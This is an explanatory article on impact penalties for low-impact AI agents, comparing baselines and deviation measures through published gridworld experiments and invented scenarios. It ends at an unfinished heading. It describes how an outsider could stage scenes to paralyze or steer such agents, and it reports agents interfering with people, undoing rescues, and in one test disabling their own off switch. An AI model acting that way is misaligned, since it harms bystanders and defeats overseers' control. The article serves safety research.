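# How Impact Baselines Can Be Manipulated to Paralyze or Steer Low-Impact AI Agents

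## What a low-impact agent compares the world with

A low-impact agent is an artificial agent that maximizes its task reward minus a penalty for changing its environment. The penalty is measured against a baseline, such as the state of the environment when the agent started or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. A person or system that controls part of the environment can sometimes change the agent's choices by manipulating the baseline or the effects the agent's actions will have relative to it. The manipulator may want to paralyze the agent, so that it does nothing because every useful action carries too large a penalty. Or the manipulator may want to steer the agent toward a particular course of action by making the alternatives carry larger penalties. Most published work treats these failures as design flaws that occur without an adversary, and the claim that an adversary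 could exploit them is usually inferred from the definitions of the baseline and penalty.

### Why designers penalize side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the motivation with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. This is the reason for penalizing change itself. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people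 want.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At every step the agent receives

total reward = r − λ · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ the baseline state. The deviation measure d is the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight λ sets how much impact counts against the task. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks require irreversible changes. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not.

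The comparison with inaction goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015, cited by later authors by its 2017 release). Their agent maximizes U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, R the impact penalty and μ the weight. Their reference world is one in which the AI never came on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagined the start signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. R measures how much the future differs depending on whether the signal gets through. In one version, the comparison covers millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Later work replaced "never switched on" with "switched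 on, but doing nothing". Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the two are not quite the same, because an agent's mere presence can influence what happens around it.

Designers still use penalties of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a low-impact term among the five objectives of an agent meant to accept shutdown. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a simpler, related penalty on language-model agents for doing favors that harm an absent team. With the penalty, the rate of harm among favors designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the rate at which agents granted favors at all fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty targets one named harm and needs no baseline, but it reduces useful help along with harm, which is the same tradeoff that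 λ governs.

### Three baselines in one room

Two of the three common baselines depend on a definition of doing nothing. Designers designate one action, the no-op, as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as the agent being off for that time step.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step since it started. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had chosen the no-op instead of its latest action, with everything earlier unchanged.

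An invented example shows how much baselines can differ. A room has a box by the near wall, a vase in the middle and a sofa under the window. A robot has to carry the box to the far wall. In the first step, it lifts the box and walks into the vase, breaking it, while another person pushes the sofa over to the bookcase. In the second step, the robot sets the box down by the far wall. The example uses the crudest deviation measure, a count of the objects that differ from the baseline.

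| Room after step two | Box | Vase | Sofa | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it actually is | far wall | broken | bookcase | |
| Starting-state baseline | near wall | whole | window | 3 |
| Initial inaction baseline | near wall | whole | bookcase | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | robot's arms | broken | bookcase | 1 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the sofa, which it never touched. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist changes from any source, including other people (interference). The initial inaction baseline doesn't penalize the robot for the sofa, because the person would have moved it anyway. But it still penalizes the robot for the vase at every later step, which can give an agent a reason to undo its own effects (offsetting). The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the vase only in step one, because by step two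 the broken vase is part of the baseline.

The entry "robot's arms" depends on how the no-op is defined. If the no-op means holding position, the box stays there. If it means cutting the power, the box drops, and the reference room includes the results of the fall. Amodei and colleagues used this example of a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box to show that ceasing to act may not be passive at all.

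The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground a few steps later, the smash is already the default outcome, so a comparison with the previous step shows no impact. The usual fix is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one rollout from the current state, with the vase in mid-air, and another from the stepwise baseline state, with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go.

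Rollouts also distort the comparison, because the predicted agent takes one action and then does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues object that, in such a forecast, an agent considering a jump cannot plan for its landing, so a safe sequence of moves can look like an accident.

### Two ways to measure the difference

Counting objects works for an invented room but not for much else. The measured impact also depends on how the designer represents the scene. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. An older alternative checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. That measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

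Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, asks instead how much harder all other states have become to reach than they would be from the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to get from s to x under the best policy for getting there, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, R(s; x) is just the probability of ever reaching x. The room has twelve possible states, because the box can be in three places, the sofa can be in two, and the vase can be whole or broken. Suppose the robot can move the box and the sofa but cannot mend the vase. It can reach all twelve states while the vase is whole, but only six once the vase is broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 6/12, or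 0.5. There is no penalty for moving the box, because the robot can move it back.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with a function Qᵢ(s, a) that gives the most reward the agent could still collect on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change relative to the no-op, divided by the total the agent could attain after the no-op:

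d = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 while the vase is intact. Breaking the vase reduces the goal that involves it to 0 and leaves the other unchanged, so the penalty is 10/20, again 0.5. The goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behavior in their small grid-shaped test worlds.

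Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids an imminent shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

### When the agent acts

Let the agent weigh an action a against the no-op. It prefers a if r(a) − λ·d(a) is greater than r(no-op) − λ·d(no-op), or, with the terms rearranged, if

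r(a) − r(no-op) > λ · (d(a) − d(no-op))

The agent acts only if the difference in reward between acting and doing nothing exceeds λ times the difference in deviation. The same rule applies to any two courses of action, including plans of several steps if rewards and deviations are summed over each plan. Because only the difference in deviation matters, a penalty that is the same whatever the agent does has no effect on its choice.

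The rule follows from elementary algebra, and published experiments illustrate it. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty is also 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. A test by Krakovna and colleagues shows the cancellation. The environment in this test changes on its own, and the starting state soon becomes permanently unreachable. The older all-or-nothing measure was then at its maximum whatever the agent did, and the agent behaved much like one with no penalty.

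In the room example, suppose the penalty uses the initial inaction baseline and the simple count, and is applied once, at the end. Delivering the box through the vase earns 10, going around takes an extra step and earns 9, and standing still earns 0. After the penalty, the scores are 10 − 2λ, 9 − λ and 0, so the robot delivers the box with the vase intact, as its designer hoped, when λ is between 1 and 9. At λ = 3, for example, the scores are 4, 6 and 0.

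That comfortable range depends on the room, not the robot. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They judged this unsafe because a designer might take a million small steps while the AI still does nothing, then skip past all the safe values to a dangerous one in the next step.

### What a manipulator can change

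No one in these papers tries to exploit the rule. The ways an outsider could exploit it follow from the inequality. The figures below are for the same invented room, with λ fixed at 3.

The outsider can paralyze the robot by raising the deviation of every useful action. If the outsider ties threads from the box to three ornaments, moving the box moves them too, so each route changes three more things. Going through the vase now scores −5, going around it scores −3, and standing still scores 0, so the robot stands still. The designer could fix this by setting λ between 1 and 2.25. With eight threads, no value of λ makes the robot go around the vase; the robot either stays put or goes through the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI could be paralyzed even without an adversary, because people might notice and discuss anything it did, and that discussion alone could have large consequences.

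One way to steer an agent is to increase the deviation that results from doing nothing. This requires a baseline that can penalize inaction, and the starting-state baseline is the obvious one. Suppose the other person starts moving four pieces of furniture instead of one. Standing by now scores −12, and delivering the box by the careful route scores −6. If the robot could spend its whole time blocking the person, losing 2 points for effort, it would score −2 and choose to do that. An outsider could therefore get the robot to obstruct the person just by giving that person more to move. This method is weaker with the initial inaction baseline, because the no-op has no penalty until the agent has done something. It doesn't work with the stepwise baseline, under which not acting always has zero penalty, as Turner and colleagues intended.

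The remaining option is to lower the deviation of a harmful action. With one sofa and the initial inaction baseline again, the outsider can do this by rigging the vase to fall if the robot stays idle, so that the baseline contains a broken vase. Going through the vase then differs from the baseline only in the box and scores 7. Going around also leaves the vase whole, which counts as a second deviation, and scores 3. The robot therefore breaks a vase that would have survived the detour. Relative reachability without discounting does not help, because neither route is penalized and the shorter one wins by 10 to 9. The harmful action must still earn more reward than the safe one, but when their deviations are equal, any advantage is enough, however large λ is. The agent is then indifferent to the harm, which is the problem Amodei and colleagues set out to solve.

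How an outsider can influence these quantities depends on what the outsider controls. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem into a default world, a measure of impact and a prediction model. The designer fixes the measure, along with λ and the no-op. An outsider can more easily influence the default world and the predictions.

Someone who controls the scene before the agent starts can set both the starting-state baseline and the state from which the initial inaction baseline unfolds. Anyone who controls later events can change what the no-op leads to. An event cancels out of an inaction comparison if it happens whatever the agent does and the agent's actions don't affect it, so a manipulator needs events that depend on the agent's choice. Other actors readily supply these because they respond to what they see. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that this can happen without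 any intent to manipulate. If the start signal failed, the people in charge would likely try to turn the AI on again, so the "AI never on" world would soon contain an AI.

Finally, someone could manipulate what the agent believes. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty itself, using its own probability estimates. They feared that an AI that modified the machinery behind those estimates would also change the penalty. False information from outside would have a similar effect, since an agent that wrongly expects the vase to fall anyway will calculate no penalty for breaking it. The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues could not show this effect, because they gave the agent a perfect model of what the no-op would do.

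A baseline can count a rigged vase as normal because it describes what would happen by default, not what should happen. In 2020 a commenter, adamShimi, asked Vika whether an impact measure should attach a value to the baseline, since the default is sometimes good and sometimes terrible. She replied that the baseline stands for "what happens by default" and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures try to do without. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also interprets the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance.

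The reply is sound as a definition, but it causes problems even when all parties are honest. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing with a known safe policy instead of the no-op. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts could write such a policy for a given task, though doing so takes time and is not always feasible. Without one, the penalty treats a default that somebody built the same as one that came about naturally.

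Turner and colleagues identified the assumption that designers make with each baseline. Designers who use the starting-state baseline assume that the initial state is already arranged to serve the right objective. Those who use initial inaction assume that processes under way at the start will arrange the world that way, and those who use stepwise inaction assume that these processes will keep doing so in response to the agent. A manipulator who does some of this arranging can make any of these assumptions false without tampering with the agent.

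## A starting scene arranged by an outsider

The starting-state baseline is the easiest for an outsider to arrange because it is a single scene, fixed when the agent starts. An agent that uses it has a reason to interfere with anyone who changes that scene, and several experiments have produced this interference without an adversary.

### The sushi belt, the pallet and the toy train

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid-shaped restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action the agent takes. A dish of sushi rides on the belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and no penalty for moving. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

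They trained agents with each of the three baselines, combined with three measures of impact: relative reachability, attainable utility and the older check of whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. A score of 1 meant that the agent reached the goal and left the sushi alone, and a score of 0 meant that it took the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no impact penalty. With either inaction baseline, all three measures scored close to 1.

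For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight reliably prevented the interference. Tuning λ could not help because the agent loses no reward by taking the sushi, so under the decision rule any positive λ makes taking it worthwhile.

An agent using the older measure left the sushi alone even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the penalty was constant and so didn't affect its choice. In an AXRP podcast interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld, where even pushing the dish off the belt doesn't restore the starting scene.

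Turner and colleagues found the same behavior in a level called Interference, where a pallet moves toward a person and stops if the agent touches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a hidden penalty of 2 for stopping the pallet, so an agent that does both scores −1. They compared seven agents, including versions of AUP that each changed one design choice. Only the version with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. Since it differed from the full AUP agent only in its baseline, the baseline probably caused the behavior.

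In a third test, from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), agents had to reach a purple door across a room where a toy train ran along a track. One comparison agent, penalized for any departure from the features of the starting scene, immediately broke the train, keeping the train where it had been. Judging by the list of features, this reduced the penalty because a train that has moved on differs from the starting scene in two location features, while a broken train that stays put differs only in being broken.

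### The trader's crates

The meal, the pallet and the train are ordinary events that nobody in these experiments arranged to exploit the agent. But the agent does the same calculation whoever set the scene. The invented example below applies the definition to a scene that somebody set on purpose.

A robot delivers parcels across a shared storeroom. It has time for ten trips, and each delivery adds 1 to its score. At the end of the shift, it loses points for every crate or fixture that is out of its starting place, with λ = 3. The designer has exempted the parcels from this penalty. The night before the robot's first shift, a trader stacks four crates in front of a rival's door. In the morning the storeroom manager, who is entitled to move them, moves them to the far wall. The robot can carry crates back, but each crate takes a trip it could have used for a delivery.

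| Plan | Deliveries | Crates out of place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the crates by the wall | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Carry two back | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Carry all four back | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gives up four of its ten deliveries to block the rival's door again. The trader never tampered with the robot, its reward or λ, and he doesn't have to be there then. If he came back to collect his own crates, the robot would try to return those too.

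The designer could stop this by setting λ below 1, because returning a crate would then reduce the penalty by less than the value of the delivery the robot gives up. But at that weight the robot would also smash any fixture if doing so saved it a trip, which is the kind of damage the penalty is meant to prevent.

Suppose the manager instead loads the crates onto a truck, which leaves before the robot can intervene. Every plan then carries the same penalty of 12. Ten deliveries score −2, six score −6 and standing still scores −12. This is the same order as with no penalty, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the ranking. The penalty can affect the robot's choice when the crates are by the wall, because the robot can still give up 1 in reward to remove 3 in penalty.

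The robot can't undo a permanent change, but it can try to prevent one. If it sees the truck coming and can block the gate by skipping two deliveries, blocking scores 8 and letting the truck go scores −2. The sushi agent likewise could not have restored an eaten meal, but it could take the dish away before anyone ate it.

The deviation measure affects which changes the robot resists. Under relative reachability without discounting, the robot isn't penalized for crates by the far wall, because it could still carry them back, so it has no reason to move them. It is penalized if the truck leaves with the crates, because it couldn't retrieve them, so with a large enough λ it would still block the gate. To exploit this agent, the trader would need to arrange a scene where the robot couldn't undo any change other people made.

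Designers sometimes use this baseline even though they know its weakness. Partnership on AI trained agents for SafeLife, a benchmark of randomly generated boards, some of which change on their own. A simple impact penalty punished the agents whenever a cell changed from its starting state. This was easy to do, but the organization warned that it was "not a good way to measure side effects".

### Inferring what people want from the room

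Shah and colleagues turned the assumption behind the starting-state baseline, that people have already arranged the scene to suit themselves, into a learning method. Their robot sees one state, s₀, at the moment it starts. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some number of steps before that, and it asks which preferences would make her likely to leave the room in this condition. If θ stands for the weights that Alice might put on features such as broken vases, the robot looks for the θ that maximizes

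p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every history τ that ends in s₀. Each history's probability comes from a model in which Alice usually picks the better action when the difference is large and chooses almost at random when it is small. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and the task reward it was given.

The method can distinguish wanted effects from unwanted ones, which a plain impact penalty cannot. In a room with an intact vase beside Alice's route, the robot inferred that she disliked broken vases and walked around it. In another test, it saw two apples in a basket that had started empty and harvested more, although its specified reward was zero. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the other battery. Robots with penalties based on deviation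 or reachability left the apples on the trees, and they let the train stop when the task reward didn't include it.

All of this depends on Alice having arranged the scene. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how the environment works, because otherwise it could hardly tell what people did from what happened by itself. But that knowledge doesn't help it tell one person's work from another's.

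Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crates would end up in front of the door 90% of the time if Alice wanted it blocked and 10% of the time if she didn't care. A robot that started out thinking the two equally likely would, on seeing the crates, be 90% confident that she wanted the door blocked. But if the trader would have put the crates there in either case, they are no evidence of what Alice wants, and the robot should stay at 50%.

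A staged scene can do more damage when the agent infers preferences from it than when the agent is under an impact penalty. The penalty only makes the agent protect what is there, whereas an inferred preference can give it new tasks. An outsider who puts two apples in the basket could lead the robot to start a harvest that Alice never wanted. Shah and colleagues doubted whether learning tasks this way was desirable, since the robot might perform an inferred task instead of the one Alice had set.

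How long the robot thinks Alice has been in the room also matters. In the paper's tests, a robot that overestimated this time could still infer what to avoid, because a vase that has survived many steps is stronger evidence that somebody cares about it. But it was worse at inferring tasks, because a person who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. Such a robot could therefore mistake a fragile barrier put up an hour ago for one that people had respected for months, while somebody who wanted to stage apple picking as a task would need to put more apples in the basket.

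Later work extended the idea but kept the assumption. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice the human made from all possible states. Its example is an untrodden carpet, from which a robot can reasonably infer that people avoid walking there. If somebody had laid a new carpet that morning, the robot would have the same evidence. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained agents in simulated physical environments to reproduce a particular skill from a single state. They took that state from an expert already performing the skill, so the test provides little evidence about scenes that somebody has faked.

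Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere in changing environments because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train is some evidence against this. The robot put no weight on the train's position, since that position did not help explain Alice's behavior, and the robot reached the door without breaking anything. But the train is an easy case because it moves by itself. A person placed the trader's crates, and the method is designed to detect the effects of human actions like this.

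Shah and colleagues suggested two extensions that might help, though they proposed them for other reasons. The robot could model the room as the work of several people with different goals. It could also tell Alice when the inferred preferences conflict with her instructions and ask her what she wants. In the storeroom, asking the manager one question would probably be enough.

### Comparing with inaction instead

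The standard response to interference is to replace the starting-state baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) replaces it with stepwise inaction. Under either a stepwise or an initial inaction baseline, the manager also moves the crates in the comparison world. With the initial inaction baseline, the robot in the storeroom now scores 10 for leaving the crates by the wall and 6 − 12 = −6 for carrying them all back. It therefore makes its ten deliveries, and the rival's door stays clear.

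This removes the robot's reason to defend the scene against changes that other people would have made anyway, but the robot still has a reason not to change the scene itself. If the manager stays at home, the crates remain in front of the door in the baseline, and the robot gets a penalty of 3 for each one it leaves somewhere else. The same approach also doesn't help a robot that infers preferences from the room, because that robot uses the starting scene as evidence.

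*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave the reply a formal basis. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore gets an auxiliary reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. On its own, this reward also causes interference. Once a person has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent earns more by taking the sushi away first.

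Their definition of interference uses a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any other policy would earn more than the baseline policy from the auxiliary reward alone, with the task reward removed. In their two-state example, the default action moves the agent permanently from the first state to the second. With a discount of 0.99, their formula gives the agent a reason to stay in the first state unless future tasks in the second are at least 100 times as likely as those in the first.

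To remove the incentive, they added an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the start. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent is rewarded only when both have finished. If it needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth

V = γ^max(n, n′)

In the reference agent's world, the person has eaten the sushi, so for any task that needs it, n′ is infinite and V is zero. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi. More generally, V can never exceed γ^n′, the value the agent gets by following the baseline policy itself. This bound is the core of the paper's proof that no interference incentive remains in deterministic environments.

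In a test version of the sushi level, the agent had to take a longer path to the goal to interfere. It did so once per episode without the baseline policy, but went straight to the goal with it. When a neural network estimated the future-task values, the baseline policy cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, and the number of side effects in the other test levels stayed the same.

Chance events are still a problem. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when that happens and avoid breaking the vase itself the other 90% of the time. To do both, it has to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion. They suggested fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation, but didn't know how to do the same outside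 a simulation.

The formula shows how an outsider could use this gap. If a future task needs the vase and the agent stands by, its vase and the reference agent's each survive independently with probability 0.9, so the task is worth 0.81 without discounting. If the agent keeps the person out, the task is worth 0.9. The gain from interfering is largest when the person is as likely to come as not. The task is then worth 0.5 if the agent interferes and 0.25 if it doesn't. The trader can't keep the manager away from his crates, but if he can make it uncertain whether the manager will come, he restores some of the robot's reason to guard them.

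## A vase on a conveyor belt, where harm was the default from the start

The initial inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with other people, but it also includes any damage that would have happened without the agent. If a vase would have broken, the baseline contains a broken vase, and an agent that saves the vase is penalized for changing the world.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt. If the agent does nothing, the vase falls off the end and breaks. Rescuing the vase earns the agent 50 points, and it loses nothing for moving around. Each episode is 20 steps long. The designer wants the agent to lift the vase off and leave it alone. With several deviation measures, the agent lifted it off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt.

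### The penalty, step by step

The agent collects the reward once but is penalized at every step while the vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. In the example below, the reward and the number of steps come from the experiment, and the other figures are invented. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks in step 4. The agent lifts it off the belt in step 1, then either keeps it off or puts it back near the end of the belt in step 3. The deviation is 1 in any step when the vase's place or condition differs from the baseline.

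| Step | Vase in the baseline | Vase kept off | Deviation | Vase put back | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on belt | off belt | 1 | off belt | 1 |
| 2 | on belt | off belt | 1 | off belt | 1 |
| 3 | on belt | off belt | 1 | on belt, elsewhere | 1 |
| 4 | broken | off belt | 1 | on belt | 1 |
| 5 to 20 | broken | off belt | 16 | broken | 0 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 4 |

Keeping the vase scores 50 − 20λ, putting it back scores 50 − 4λ, and never touching it scores 0. At λ = 1, the scores are 30, 46 and 0. Putting the vase back beats keeping it at any positive λ, and above λ = 12.5 the agent doesn't touch the vase. The vase therefore breaks no matter which positive weight the designer chooses.

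Whether the rescue has a penalty at all depends on the deviation measure. Suppose the vase can only be off the belt, on the belt or broken, and that it takes one step to put it back and one more for it to break. The baseline vase is already broken, and the agent's vase is off the belt. The deviation per step is then:

| Measure | No discount (γ = 1) | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline | 0 | 0.020 |
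| Relative reachability, losses only | 0 | 0.007 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.667 | 0.670 |

Without discounting, the first two measures give no penalty because the agent could still put the vase back on the belt and let it break. With discounting, they give a small penalty because breaking the vase would take two steps. A measure that includes gains gives a large penalty either way, because an intact vase makes states reachable that are no longer reachable in the baseline, where the vase is broken.

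The experiment followed this pattern. With the initial inaction baseline and discounting, the return measure and relative reachability both scored 0, meaning the agent put the vase back. With the undiscounted versions, it left the vase off the belt, provided that relative reachability counted only losses. Every measure that included gains led to offsetting. When discounted attainable utility counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues thought was probably because learning had not converged. Even a small discounted penalty was enough to cause offsetting, because the agent lost nothing by putting the vase back. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98.

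Krakovna and colleagues listed undiscounted relative reachability with a penalty only for losses among the best combinations they tested, but it ignores every effect the agent could reverse. Because it doesn't penalize gains, the agent disabled its own off switch in another test. Versions that counted gains left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt. With the initial inaction baseline, no measure passed all of the paper's tests.

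Turner and colleagues found the same behavior in a level called Offset, where the agent earns 1 for rescuing a vase from a belt and gets a hidden penalty of 2 for putting it back. Of the seven agents they compared, only two put it back, AUP with the initial inaction baseline and relative reachability, which used the same baseline with discounting. The full AUP agent differed from the failing AUP version only in using the stepwise baseline. It left the vase off the belt because that baseline penalizes the rescue only once. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives the same reason for using the stepwise baseline.

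### Someone else's cabinet

Nobody in these tests put the vase on the belt to exploit the agent, but in the invented example below, somebody does.

A depot has a belt that feeds a crusher. A robot earns 10 for cleaning the belt, and to do so it has to stop the belt for three steps of its 20-step shift. At each step, the robot loses λ = 1 for every piece of property, other than the belt, whose condition differs from the initial inaction baseline. Before the robot starts, the trader from the storeroom puts his rival's cabinet on the belt. The crusher will destroy the cabinet in step 1 unless somebody stops the belt.

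If the robot cleans the belt and then restarts it, the cabinet lasts three steps longer than in the baseline, and the robot scores 10 − 3 = 7. If it cleans the belt and saves the cabinet, it scores 10 − 20 = −10. Doing nothing scores 0. The robot therefore cleans the belt, restarts it and crushes the cabinet.

Suppose the rival notices that the belt has stopped and takes his cabinet home, where the robot can't reach it. Cleaning the belt then scores −10. A robot that foresees this will refuse to clean the belt, even though saving the cabinet was never part of its task. If it could take the cabinet back easily enough, it would have a reason to do so, because the rival recovered it only as a result of the robot's action. If the rival would have arrived in time anyway, the baseline would include an intact cabinet and the robot would have no reason to destroy it. The trader can therefore exploit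 only rescues that depend on the robot.

The general conditions follow from the decision rule. Let r be the task reward and δ the deviation per step while the property is safe. The rescue lasts T steps if the agent leaves it alone and k steps if the agent undoes it, and undoing it costs c in reward. The three scores are:

- r − λδT for completing the task and leaving the property safe
- r − λδk − c for completing the task and undoing the rescue
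- 0 for doing nothing

The agent completes the destruction if λδ(T − k) > c and r > λδk + c. It avoids the task if r is less than both λδT and λδk + c.

The trader can increase δ by putting more property on the belt. With three cabinets, cleaning the belt and crushing them scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the robot cleans the belt. With four, the score is −2, so the robot is paralyzed and leaves the belt dirty. The crusher destroys the cabinets in both cases.

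A lower λ helps only if the robot loses points for undoing the rescue. Suppose it loses 2 points for restarting the belt. At λ = 0.1, it would spare a single cabinet, because crushing it would reduce the penalty by only 1.7. If there were two cabinets, it would crush both, because that would reduce the penalty by 3.4.

Naiff and Goel note that an agent may also have taken an impactful action while it was not reasoning about low impact. The initial inaction baseline would then give it an incentive to reverse the action as far as possible, even if the reversal were harmful. If the depot added the penalty after a week but calculated the baseline from the first day, the robot would have a reason to feed what it had rescued that week into the crusher.

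Undiscounted relative reachability with losses only would protect the cabinet, but only while the robot could still have it crushed. Suppose the trader chooses the last run before the depot dismantles the crusher. After that run, a robot that has saved the cabinet can no longer reach the crushed state, which counts as a lost option. With the same three conditions as for the vase, the deviation rises from 0 to 1/3. This gives the robot a reason to send the cabinet through the crusher before the run ends, or to avoid stopping the belt.

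### The open door

The designer can't simply forbid offsetting, because people sometimes want it. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should undo its own action by closing the door.

Suppose the trip earns 10, the time spent closing the door reduces that by 1, and λ = 3. Only the vase counts toward the deviation. With the initial inaction baseline and a single penalty at the end, leaving the door open scores 10 − 3 = 7 and closing it scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent closes the door.

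With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent loses 3 when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Closing the door afterward doesn't recover those points, so the agent scores 7 if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it. If the deviation measure also counts gains, the agent loses another 3 for closing the door, because by then the vase would break by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the initial inaction baseline in this paper, although their earlier paper had favored the stepwise one.

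Vika distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting by asking whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase is the purpose of the belt task, so the agent shouldn't undo it. An open door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo the side effects of opening it. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between the consequences of completing a task and the states an agent passes through to complete it.

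This distinction doesn't protect the cabinet. The robot stops the belt to clean it, just as the other agent opens the door to leave. The cabinet survives as a side effect of stopping the belt, and restarting the belt undoes that effect. Closing the door saves something while restarting the belt destroys something, but the baseline doesn't record which outcome is better. Vika defends the baseline on the grounds that it filters out effects the agent did not cause. That is reasonable for a crusher running by itself, but less convincing when the robot stops the crusher and then switches it back on.

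In a comment on Vika's post about her example of a car approaching a red light, Stuart Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs more semantic structure, meaning information about what changes mean to people. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should distinguish large effects from small ones. She later agreed that impact measures were unlikely to work without any semantic structure. The cabinet example supports Armstrong's point, since the robot can't determine from the size of an effect alone whether to preserve or undo it. Counting only losses supplies some of that information, but it fails when the rescue is irreversible.

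### Rewarding the finished state

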